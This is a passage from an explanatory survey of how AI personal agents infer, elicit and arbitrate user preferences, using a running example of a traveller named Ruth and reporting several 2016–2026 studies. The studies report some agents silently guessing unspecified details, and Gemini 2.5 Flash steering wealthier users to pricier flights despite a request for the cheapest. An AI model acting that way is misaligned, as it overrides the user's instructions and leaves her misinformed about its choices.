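Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's advantages over y on the two utilities, t is the average weight on the first, and τ is the typical variation in that weight. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% at zero and approaches 0% below it and 100% above it. If only cost and rest matter, with t at 0.55 and τ at 0.05, Ruth picks A over B about 46% of the time, because A leads by 4 on cost and trails by 5 on rest. She picks B over C every time, because B leads by 1 on both and the weight makes no difference.

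When a user switches between two options because she cannot rank them, an agent that assumes she has a single utility function will mistake the switching for error. If the agent is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, where the rater must pick one of two answers, is "flawed from the start". They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable and having the agent learn several utility functions. In a small simulation, 100 choices of this kind were enough to recover the general shape of two hidden utility functions. They also prove that, with incomparability allowed, neither acting at once nor doing nothing dominates deferring to a person who chooses without error.

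The word "requires" in the paper's title is too strong for this result. Only an agent with no uncertainty is sure to stop deferring after forced choices. One that stays uncertain about Ruth may keep deferring even if it wrongly assumes that her preferences are complete. Proving that nothing dominates deferring is also weaker than proving that deferring is best. When deferring and acting are themselves unranked, the theory leaves the agent undecided, and a designer has to add a rule that makes it defer. The point about data is more convincing. If Ruth keeps changing her mind about A and B but never about B and C, she is probably facing a real trade-off, and an agent that records only her picks will mistake her changes of mind for carelessness.

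### SimGuide and the order of contexts

Shah (2026), in *SimGuide*, tested arbitration between whole contexts, such as Ruth's work and her family. The framework gives an agent a separate record, called a Sim, for each part of a user's life. A record contains weighted priorities, hard constraints, soft constraints that the agent may trade off, and a style of communication. It can also include worked examples of how the user applied a constraint in the past. The active records have an order of priority, and arbitration works in three steps:

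Π₀ = all plans that break no hard constraint in any active record

U_k(ρ) = (total weight of the priorities in record k that plan ρ satisfies) − λ × (number of soft constraints in record k that ρ breaks)

Π_r = the plans in Π_{r−1} with the highest U for the record ranked r, for r = 1, …, m

The agent first removes every plan that breaks a hard constraint. From the rest, it keeps the plans that score highest on the top record, then uses the second record to choose among those, and so on through all m active records. λ sets the penalty for breaking a soft constraint. This is a lexicographic ordering of contexts, so no benefit to Ruth's family could outweigh any loss on her work record. The family record can still matter because a plan either satisfies a priority or doesn't, which allows ties. If her work record says "under $300", flights at $160 and $280 tie on that priority, and the agent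 may use the family record to choose between them. The formula assumes that at least one plan satisfies all the hard constraints.

Shah told language models the order of the records and asked them to use it to resolve conflicts, rather than having the agent run this calculation. The tests used 47 planning tasks and nine synthetic users with 28 records in total. The table shows average scores for how well the plans satisfied the users' constraints, where 1 is perfect.

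| What the agent received | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.353 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Five similar past decisions | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Separate records, no arbitration | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
| One merged profile, no arbitration | 0.605 | 0.764 | 0.924 |
| Separate records with arbitration | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| The same, plus worked examples | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.956 |

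On the three models, separate records with an arbitration instruction beat retrieval of past decisions by 0.210, 0.205 and 0.144. Shah had generated the past decisions from the same records, so the agents differed more in the form of their information than in its source. Without the arbitration instruction, separate records did worse than a single merged profile on all three models. Dividing a user's life into contexts seems to hurt if the agent has no instruction for handling conflicts between them.

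The separate records themselves may add nothing. In a later run on GPT-4o, a merged profile with the same arbitration instruction scored 0.788, against 0.793 for separate records, a difference that could easily be chance. Shah concludes that arbitration accounts for most of the gain. However, the merged profile scored 0.765 without the instruction in the same run, so its improvement with the instruction could also be chance. The instruction clearly helps an agent with separate records, but whether it helps one with a merged profile is much less clear.

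The scoring is also rough. GPT-4o judged all the plans, including its own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 560 of them again. The two judges agreed only weakly on whether a plan satisfied a particular constraint (Cohen's kappa was 0.345, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Their scores for the same plan differed by 0.243 on average, which is more than any of the gains over retrieval. But they ranked the six set-ups in the same order for both of the models they compared, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes of the gaps. No people judged the plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, already scored perfectly on 35 of the 47 tasks when it used separate records and arbitration, so the benchmark is of little use for evaluating current models.

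The synthetic users also had tidy records and a priority order. Ruth may never have decided whether work or family comes first on a trip that mixes them, and telling her agent to follow her order of priorities won't help until she has one.

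## Inferring wants from behaviour

Ruth has never told her agent whether work or family comes first, but it has a long record of which flights she took, which emails she answered first and what she bought. This record is hard to interpret because the same act can have several causes.

Suppose Ruth orders a $60 box of chocolates at 11:40 on a Tuesday night. Her agent could interpret the order in at least four ways.

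| Reading | What is going on | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | She loves these chocolates | Tell her when they are on sale |
| Habit | She reorders them every month without much thought | Ask whether she still wants them |
| Lapse | She was tired, and wishes she would stop buying them | Keep chocolate out of its late-night suggestions |
| Gift | They are for her sister's birthday | Remember the date, and conclude nothing about Ruth's own tastes |

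A delivery address in Chicago would suggest that the order is a gift. It is harder to tell whether she ordered out of taste, out of habit or in a lapse, and seeing more orders won't help much, because all three explanations predict them. If the agent mistakes a lapse for a taste, it will tempt her with what she is trying to avoid.

### The inversion problem

A system that observes behaviour has to work backwards to the mental state that produced it, such as a preference or a belief. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) gives this difficulty its name and compares it to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure only how long a sound takes to return. They can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Data about people seem to need no such conversion, so the problem is easy to miss.

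Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen by watching what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they buy only small bags. The pantry detects that every bag gets finished and starts ordering bigger ones, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry's predictions are excellent, and more data would improve them without showing that the owner regrets eating so much. Three of the four researchers had already built a mathematical model of the same problem on media platforms, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In that model, some changes to a platform's content raise engagement while making users less happy, until the users abruptly quit.

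Kleinberg et al. cite an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks friends' posts ranked posts lower when the friend was of a different race from the user, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The auditors did not find this pattern in the algorithm that suggests new friends. Kleinberg et al. think this is because people scroll through posts almost automatically but stop to think before adding a friend, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure did increase the bias. An agent that learns from how Ruth taps through its suggestions while making dinner could pick up similar distortions.

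One remedy is to compare behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. If Ruth orders chocolates at night but removes them from her basket whenever she checks it in the morning, the order was more likely a lapse. A company can also survey a small group about what they regret and use the answers to correct its predictions for similar people. Search engines already make a similar correction. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on the top results partly because of their position, so engineers learned to discount those clicks. Ruth's agent could likewise discount her choice of an evening flight if it had listed that flight first. Kleinberg et al. accept that behaviour will often not fully reveal what people want. They would settle for a pantry that supplies fruit freely but treats its owner's reasons for eating Doritos as uncertain.

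They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. This definition favours Ruth's judgement when she checks her basket in the morning, which may not always be right, because someone who plans carefully may deny herself things she would have been glad to have. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a related dilemma in behavioural economics. Leaving people's choices alone respects their differences but does little to correct their mistakes, while nudging them addresses the mistakes by assuming that the same behaviour is good for everyone.

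### The same acts from opposite goals

An agent that infers wants from behaviour can mistake a lapse for a preference. Economists often model lapses with a factor b, between 0 and 1, by which a person multiplies the value of everything that happens later. Ruth buys the chocolates if tonight's pleasure, v, is greater than b times the later harm in lost money and regret. Let that harm be 10. If b is 1, her order implies that v is above 10, so the chocolates are worth it. If b is 0.5, her order implies only that v is above 5. If v is 7, for example, she would have been better off without them.

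The agent could estimate b from other choices. Some people take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, but prefer $10 next Sunday to $5 next Saturday. This reversal suggests a b well below 1. To use this estimate, though, the agent must assume, without support from the choices themselves, that Ruth's choices about next week show what she wants and that her choices about tonight contain the error.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent always needs an assumption of this sort. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Together these produce a policy π, the complete pattern of what the person does in every situation:

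p(R) = π

The agent observes Ruth's behaviour, π, and needs to find her reward function, R. But every possible R fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. Three of the planner-reward pairs that fit her behaviour perfectly are rather strange.

- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing at all, and acts as she does anyway.
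- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always chooses what is worst for her.

In this argument the agent already knows π perfectly, so watching Ruth for longer can't rule any of these out. If the agent makes no assumption about the planner, then whatever it does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair. All three strange pairs are close to the minimum length, because each needs little more than a description of π. A realistic pair needs a longer program, which has to describe Ruth's biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number on the page affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects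 her less when she buys wine. Simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward in any pair gives the same behaviour from a program of almost the same length.

Part of this argument is informal, because the ranking by simplicity depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that realistic pairs are more complex is a conjecture. The theorem also allows for planners that no designer would take seriously, such as one in which Ruth always picks the flight she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. They think people can interpret each other because they share normative assumptions, the paper's term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, because it treats errors as random. Another is that people usually mean what they say. The agent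 relies on this even when Ruth complains about having bought the chocolates, because her complaint is also behaviour that it has to interpret.

### What people say and what they reward

An agent willing to make that last assumption can compare what Ruth says matters to her (her stated preferences) with what she chooses (her revealed preferences). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the two in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM's 1,396 participants, from 35 countries, first rated how important seven attributes of a chatbot's answers were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participants scored every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

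If stated priorities predict ratings, people who care more about safety should give more credit for safe answers. The result depended on how the researchers measured attributes like safety. They first used features that a program can compute, such as the number of cautionary phrases. When a participant's priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, the matching feature added only 0.09 more points to their rating on average, which could easily be chance. When the researchers instead measured each attribute by how strongly other participants perceived it in each model, the average rose to 0.93, a clear effect. People who said they valued creativity tended to favour models that others found creative, but the computed measure of creativity did not capture what they were responding to.

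Some features missing from the survey had large effects. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points, while more refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average. They also perceived longer answers as more factual. Those answers may have contained more facts or only looked more thorough, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

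Specific remarks were more informative than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this at all. An agent probably learns more from Ruth saying "shorter, please" than from her ranking of helpfulness against creativity.

However, personal information barely improved prediction. A model trained on everyone's ratings ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. The most helpful kinds of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. People did differ in lasting ways, especially in how long they liked answers to be, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of 0.02.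 A personal agent would have much more data about Ruth, but that data would be spread over many kinds of choice.

### Predicting one person's answers

Language models seem to do much better when they have a longer history of one person. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, participants completed surveys, a personality test, economic games and experiments twice, two weeks apart. A language model then predicted each person's answers from a transcript of their two-hour interview, and scored 85% on a general survey of social attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that this score is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, so 100% would mean the model matched a person's answers as well as that person did two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives a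 similar result for Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, on which the models were right 71.7% of the time, or 87.7% of the human benchmark.

Such scores can be high even if the model has no information about the individual. Suppose 80% of travellers choose an aisle seat, and each traveller repeats their choice 90% of the time. A program that predicts "aisle" for everybody scores 0.8/0.9, or 89%.

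Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that the average answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer better than a language model with a profile of that person did. This was true in all four datasets they examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

They then looked only at how each person differed from the average. In Twin-2K-500, the same people had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences from noise. About 61% of the variation in these differences was lasting, and most of that was specific to particular questions. For example, one person might like jazz more than most people but dislike cilantro. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the language model recovered about 10%.

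Richer profiles helped only slightly. In another of the datasets, the model explained 0.1% of the variation with an empty profile, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, and fine-tuning on human answers made the question-specific predictions worse. An ordinary regression on the same records explained 9.0%, but it had also learned from other people's answers to the question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), using personality questionnaires, similarly concludes that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual.

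The language model in Twin-2K-500 did much better on questions about support for public policies than on others. The question-specific differences between people that it recovered made up 13.4% of the variation on ten policy questions, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions, even though people's lasting differences were about as large on both sets. Perhaps the profiles contained more information relevant to policy, though Ahn and colleagues could not confirm this. If so, Ruth's agent might predict her next work flight well, because her past flights are like earlier answers to almost the same question. It might still do little better than a stranger at guessing whether she wants to spend the weekend with her sister.

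### Inferring motives in layers

Even an agent that knew exactly when Ruth would next buy chocolates wouldn't know whether she would be glad of them. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the inversion problem and try to infer the motive itself, using a four-step method.

1. Observations: software takes screenshots while a person uses a computer, and a language model turns them into factual statements about what the person did.
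2. Overlapping groups: a reasoning model goes through one day's observations and groups those that recur or conflict. An observation can belong to several groups, or to none.
3. Motives: for each group, the model writes an "insight", a guess at the motivation behind the behaviour, and lists the observations that support it.
4. Repeated layers: the model applies the same grouping and interpretation to the daily insights, which gives broader insights that span several days. Each one comes with a note of the contexts in which it applies.

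The groups overlap because one act can be evidence for different motives. In the researchers' example, someone juggles many administrative tasks. This suggests a habit of taking on too much when considered alongside their volunteering for extra lab work, but "productive procrastination" when considered alongside their several unfinished high-priority tasks. The lattice can keep both interpretations, and behaviour on later days may support one more than the other.

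Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves from −3 to +3. Some statements came from latticing and others from General User Models, an earlier method that mostly reports facts and preferences. Latticing scored higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues say the extra depth doesn't sacrifice accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But 174 ratings from nine people are weak evidence for this, since the results are compatible with either no loss of accuracy or a substantial one.

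A person's agreement with an inferred motive is also doubtful evidence that it is correct. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch but told them each sketch was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. One person who saw Zhao and colleagues' insights thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. The insight may well have been right, but the evidence would be stronger if participants had also seen insights drawn from somebody else's screen and rejected them.

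The system got some motives wrong. It treated one man's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research, which made him wonder, "do I have a problem?" He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not agree that this was bad. The system also took a woman's social media visits and personal bookings as signs of pressure at work. A third participant had recorded her screen during spring break, and many of the system's insights about her applied only to that week.

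A wrongly inferred motive can be harder to correct than a false fact. Ruth can check whether she bought chocolates on Tuesday. But if her agent infers that she buys treats to cope with stress, she may not be sure whether it's right, and the agent can fit almost any later purchase to the theory. Layers add to this risk because each uses only the output of the one below, so an early misreading can become evidence for a broader one. The lattice does store links back to the original observations, which would let a user trace a bad insight to its source.

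Zhao and colleagues then built Dawn, an agent that uses the insights, and tested it with 12 other people over at least four days. They drew the insights from the first three days and the tasks from the last. For each of 35 tasks, participants compared Dawn's proposals with those of an agent that knew only facts about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, and the other agent's scored 3.84. Both agents' proposals scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These ratings cover only the proposals. When the agents carried out a sample of them, they finished 72%, and the average quality was a little below the middle of the scale.

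In one task, a participant was writing a report on AI and social media. The ordinary agent offered an outline with sources. Dawn had inferred that she turned to social media when her work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. That could be a thoughtful response to a real difficulty, but some of her browsing may have been research for the report.

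### Guessing what a user can afford

An agent may also infer wants from facts other than choices, such as how much money a person has. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) created 32 synthetic users who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All made requests that gave no hint of income, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago." Thirteen models each recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The lists covered health insurance plans, PhD programmes and flights from Denver to Chicago, which cost between $91 and $883. The researchers varied the agent's access to the user's data in 14 ways.

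- In one condition, it knew nothing about the user.
- In another, its input contained the whole profile.
- In six, it could look up the profile, with either nothing blocked or one of the five attributes blocked.
- In the last six, it could see the user's inbox and open none of the emails, two, four, six, eight or all of them.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain with reliable data. The table shows, for five of the 13, how much more their recommendations cost on average for wealthy users than for low-income users when the agent could look up everything.

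| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Access to personal data raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for low-income users, compared with having no data about them. For insurance, it raised the price by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by only $14 for low-income users.

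The agents did this even without a profile. After opening just two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $248 more for wealthy users. With the whole inbox available, the gap fell to $59. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, probably because it nearly always opened the two financial emails first and other messages later weakened their effect. When the researchers blocked financial information in the profile, the gap for flights almost disappeared. Blocking other attributes usually did not remove the gap, and hiding employment from GPT-5.5 increased its insurance gap from $122 to $171. The experiment did not vary users' purchase histories, but these could reveal wealth in much the same way.

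Priyanshu and colleagues don't claim that all this harms users. A wealthy traveller may prefer a nonstop flight in a better cabin, and someone short of money may be glad to see cheap flights first. But Ruth's bank balance shows what she could pay, which is poor evidence of what she wants to pay. The agents relied on how people with money tend to behave, but she might be well off and hate spending money on flights. The synthetic users had no tastes of their own to check the recommendations against.

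The case is much clearer when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users, from the same list. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the other two models compared on this request, so Claude mostly followed the instruction despite having the largest gap overall. The models rarely mentioned weighing anything against price, so a user would have had little reason to look for a cheaper ticket. Setting a dollar limit worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

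## When to ask, and how to help a user form a preference

An agent that guesses a user's budget from her bank balance could ask her instead. But answering ten questions about a flight might take her as much effort as booking it herself.

### What a question is worth

Suppose Ruth's agent is 70% confident that she is travelling to Chicago alone. If it books one seat and her family is coming, her loss is 20, in some unit that combines money and annoyance. Being asked a question is a loss of 4. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the agent should ask. At 85% confidence, the expected loss from guessing is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so the agent should book without asking. The two losses are equal at 80%.

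The higher the stakes, the more confident the agent should be before it acts without asking. If a mistake would mean a loss of only 10, the agent should book at 70% confidence, but if the loss would be 100, it should ask even at 95%. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) combines confidence and stakes into expected regret, which is how much worse the agent's best guess is likely to be than the choice it would make if it knew everything relevant.

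*Value of Information* (2026) describes the general rule, which comes from decision theory. The net value of a question q is

V(q) = E_y[max_a U(a | y)] − max_a U(a) − c

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a given what the agent believes now, U(a | y) is its expected utility after the user gives answer y, and c is the utility lost by asking the question. At 70% confidence, the agent expects a utility of −6 if it acts now and 0 after an answer that settles the matter, so the question is worth 0 − (−6) − 4 = 2. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. A vague question is worth less. If its answer would only reduce the chance of a mistake from 30% to 15%, expected utility would rise by 3, which is less than the 4 lost by asking.

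Learning more about the user is not enough to justify a question. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its options. An agent booking a flight for Ruth may be quite uncertain whether she likes deep-dish pizza, but it would book the same flight either way.

The calculation also changes if the user can correct a mistake. Suppose the airline allows free changes for 24 hours and Ruth reads her confirmations. The loss from a wrong booking might then be 5, so guessing at 70% confidence has an expected loss of only 1.5, and the agent should book and let her object.

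*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method for deciding when an agent should ask its user a question. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much each answer would improve its next action, and asks only if asking has a higher value than acting. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. The examples probably explain this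 lead, because without them REVOIR only matched that agent, though it asked an eleventh as many questions.

In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, the simulated user could sometimes correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then relied on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Ordinary reasoning models did not get better at asking when they reasoned for longer. At higher reasoning settings they asked very little, apparently because they spent the extra effort on improving their answers.

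REVOIR looks only one step ahead and was tested only on simulated users. It also accounts only for uncertainty that its hypotheses include. If every hypothesis has Ruth travelling alone, the agent will calculate that it loses nothing by guessing instead of asking.

### Searching, waiting and interrupting

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers two more options. The agent can search the user's records for the answer, or continue with parts of the task that don't depend on it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is somewhere in Ruth's email, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the chance falls to 21% for the second search, 14% for the third and 8% for the fourth. Eventually, asking Ruth is better than searching again.

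An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner, because Ruth can answer while it compares hotels. The agent can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When agents on several errands need the same person, the best question for her to answer next depends on all the questions waiting. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, it reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the agent knows the odds of finding each answer and that the user's answers are always correct.

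### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a more general form of the assistance game that Benavoli and colleagues used to study when an agent should defer. Earlier models of an assistant that doesn't know a person's goal treated the person as part of the environment. In the 2016 model, a human and a robot both make choices in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it watches her. If it learns, for example, that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her coffee without wanting any itself.

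A human who shares a reward with a robot has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way, and began with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. She does better to make one of each. Her own two items are then worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understands the hint will make 50 of each, worth 50. Ruth teaches her agent in a similar way when she mentions that the chocolates she ordered are for her sister.

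The basic version of the game assumes that θ never changes and that the human knows it from the start. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the human a "full information agent" and use this property to solve much larger games. The assumption is reasonable when the question is whether Ruth's family is coming to Chicago, but less reasonable when it is whether she wants to stay on for the weekend with her sister, which she has never considered.

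### 130 requests with something missing

Agents often fail to ask even when the user knows the answer. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested this with 130 underspecified tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belonged to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and the agent received a log of 3,051 past events, such as payments, workouts and restaurant bookings. The researchers made sure that each missing detail was either inferable from the log or "ask-only", meaning the agent could learn it only by asking. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests. A language model played Jordan and answered only what the agent asked.

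A task counted as a success only if the agent carried out every action and got every detail right.

| Agent | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details elicited | Tasks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 36.2% |
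| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 26.2% |

The agents could operate the phone well enough, and the questions they asked were clear, but even Claude Opus 5 asked only about one question for every three tasks. The agents asked 2.3 times as often when an app no longer offered something Jordan usually chose, so they were more likely to ask when they met an obstacle on the screen than when the request left something out.

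Ning and colleagues sorted the mistakes about Jordan's wishes that Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8-27B made in their failed tasks into four types. At least one type appeared in 89% of Sonnet's failures and 84% of Qwen's.

| Source of the detail | The agent noticed the gap | The agent didn't notice the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Silent guess: it books a car for a ride "with friends" that is one seat too small | Silent default: it books a trip on whatever dates the app had already filled in |
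| The log | Wrong inference: it records a run as the "usual morning workout", though Jordan switched to cycling a month ago | Missed inference: it books a Japanese restaurant without the bar seat that Jordan usually picks there |

A better ask-or-act calculation could prevent many silent guesses. Qwen's written reasoning often included the option of asking, followed by an argument for guessing. But the calculation can't prevent a silent default, because the agent never treats the dates as a choice it might get wrong.

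The researchers then added a step that required the agent to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. The share of ask-only details it elicited rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, but the share of its questions that were useful fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, because it asked more often about things that the log already showed or that didn't matter. Qwen 3.8-27B's success rate rose from 26.2% to 35.4%, and its share of useful questions fell by less.

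Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the costs of failures and questions. Sonnet sent 1.13 more questions per task and failed 14.6 fewer tasks in every hundred. If a failure costs 20 and a question costs 4, as in Ruth's case, the extra questions cost about 4.5 per task and save only 2.9. With questions still at 4, the extra step would be worthwhile if a failure cost more than about 31, so it makes more sense for booking a family holiday than for ordering lunch.

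With no log of the user's history, Qwen got 35% of the inferable details right. With the 50 most relevant events it got 63%, and the full log brought no further improvement. Its score on ask-only details hardly changed, and the share it elicited fell from 33.6% with no log to 21.2% with the full one. A log of past dinners can't show how many people are coming tomorrow, but it contains plausible numbers, which may make it easier for an agent to guess instead of asking.

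All the tasks involved one invented person, whose habits the researchers made clearer wherever the evidence in the log was weak. They also gave the simulated user an answer to every question the agent needed to ask, though real users often don't have an answer.

### When the user has no answer yet

Psychologists began to doubt that people always have preferences to report after finding that equivalent questions produced opposite answers. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, in which each chip was worth 25 cents.

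| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Each person first chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each. About half chose the safer bet, but about 88% priced the riskier one higher. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

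Slovic and Lichtenstein's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downward enough, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. Carelessness and indifference are unlikely to be the main causes. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes an earlier experiment with 173 students, in which those whose choices and prices conflicted reported preferences just as strong as those of consistent students. Another student chose a safer bet three times but priced the riskier one higher all three times. When Lichtenstein interviewed him, he said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices.

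The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding with better incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. A later study traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet. This gives some support to the view that people do have a stable preference between the bets and that pricing is a bad way to measure it. But Slovic points out that calling a bet overpriced doesn't establish that the choice was the person's true preference. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one with a lower cost per life saved. When others had to fill in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, only 4% of their answers implied the same choice.

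Two later experiments eliminated reversals in markets where people repeated their decisions, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. This suggests preferences can settle with practice. Ruth has probably flown often enough to know whether she likes an aisle seat. But Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019) argue in *Poorly Thought-Out Values* that people may have poorly formed or even incoherent values about unfamiliar and complicated matters, and that small changes in a question can strongly affect what they express. For example, Ruth's answer about the weekend with her sister may depend on whether the question mentions the price of the hotel.

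The formula for the value of a question fits this case poorly because it treats the answer as information about a preference that already exists. Slovic quotes the view that people who design such questions should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". An agent that took this approach would give Ruth what she needs to form a preference she can defend.

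### Learning what to care about

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) proposes CoPref, a model of how an agent can help a user form preferences. In CoPref, a user starts with preferences about only a few features of a product and forms more during the conversation. The model adapts a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs | Example for Ruth's hotel |
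|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The most she will pay |
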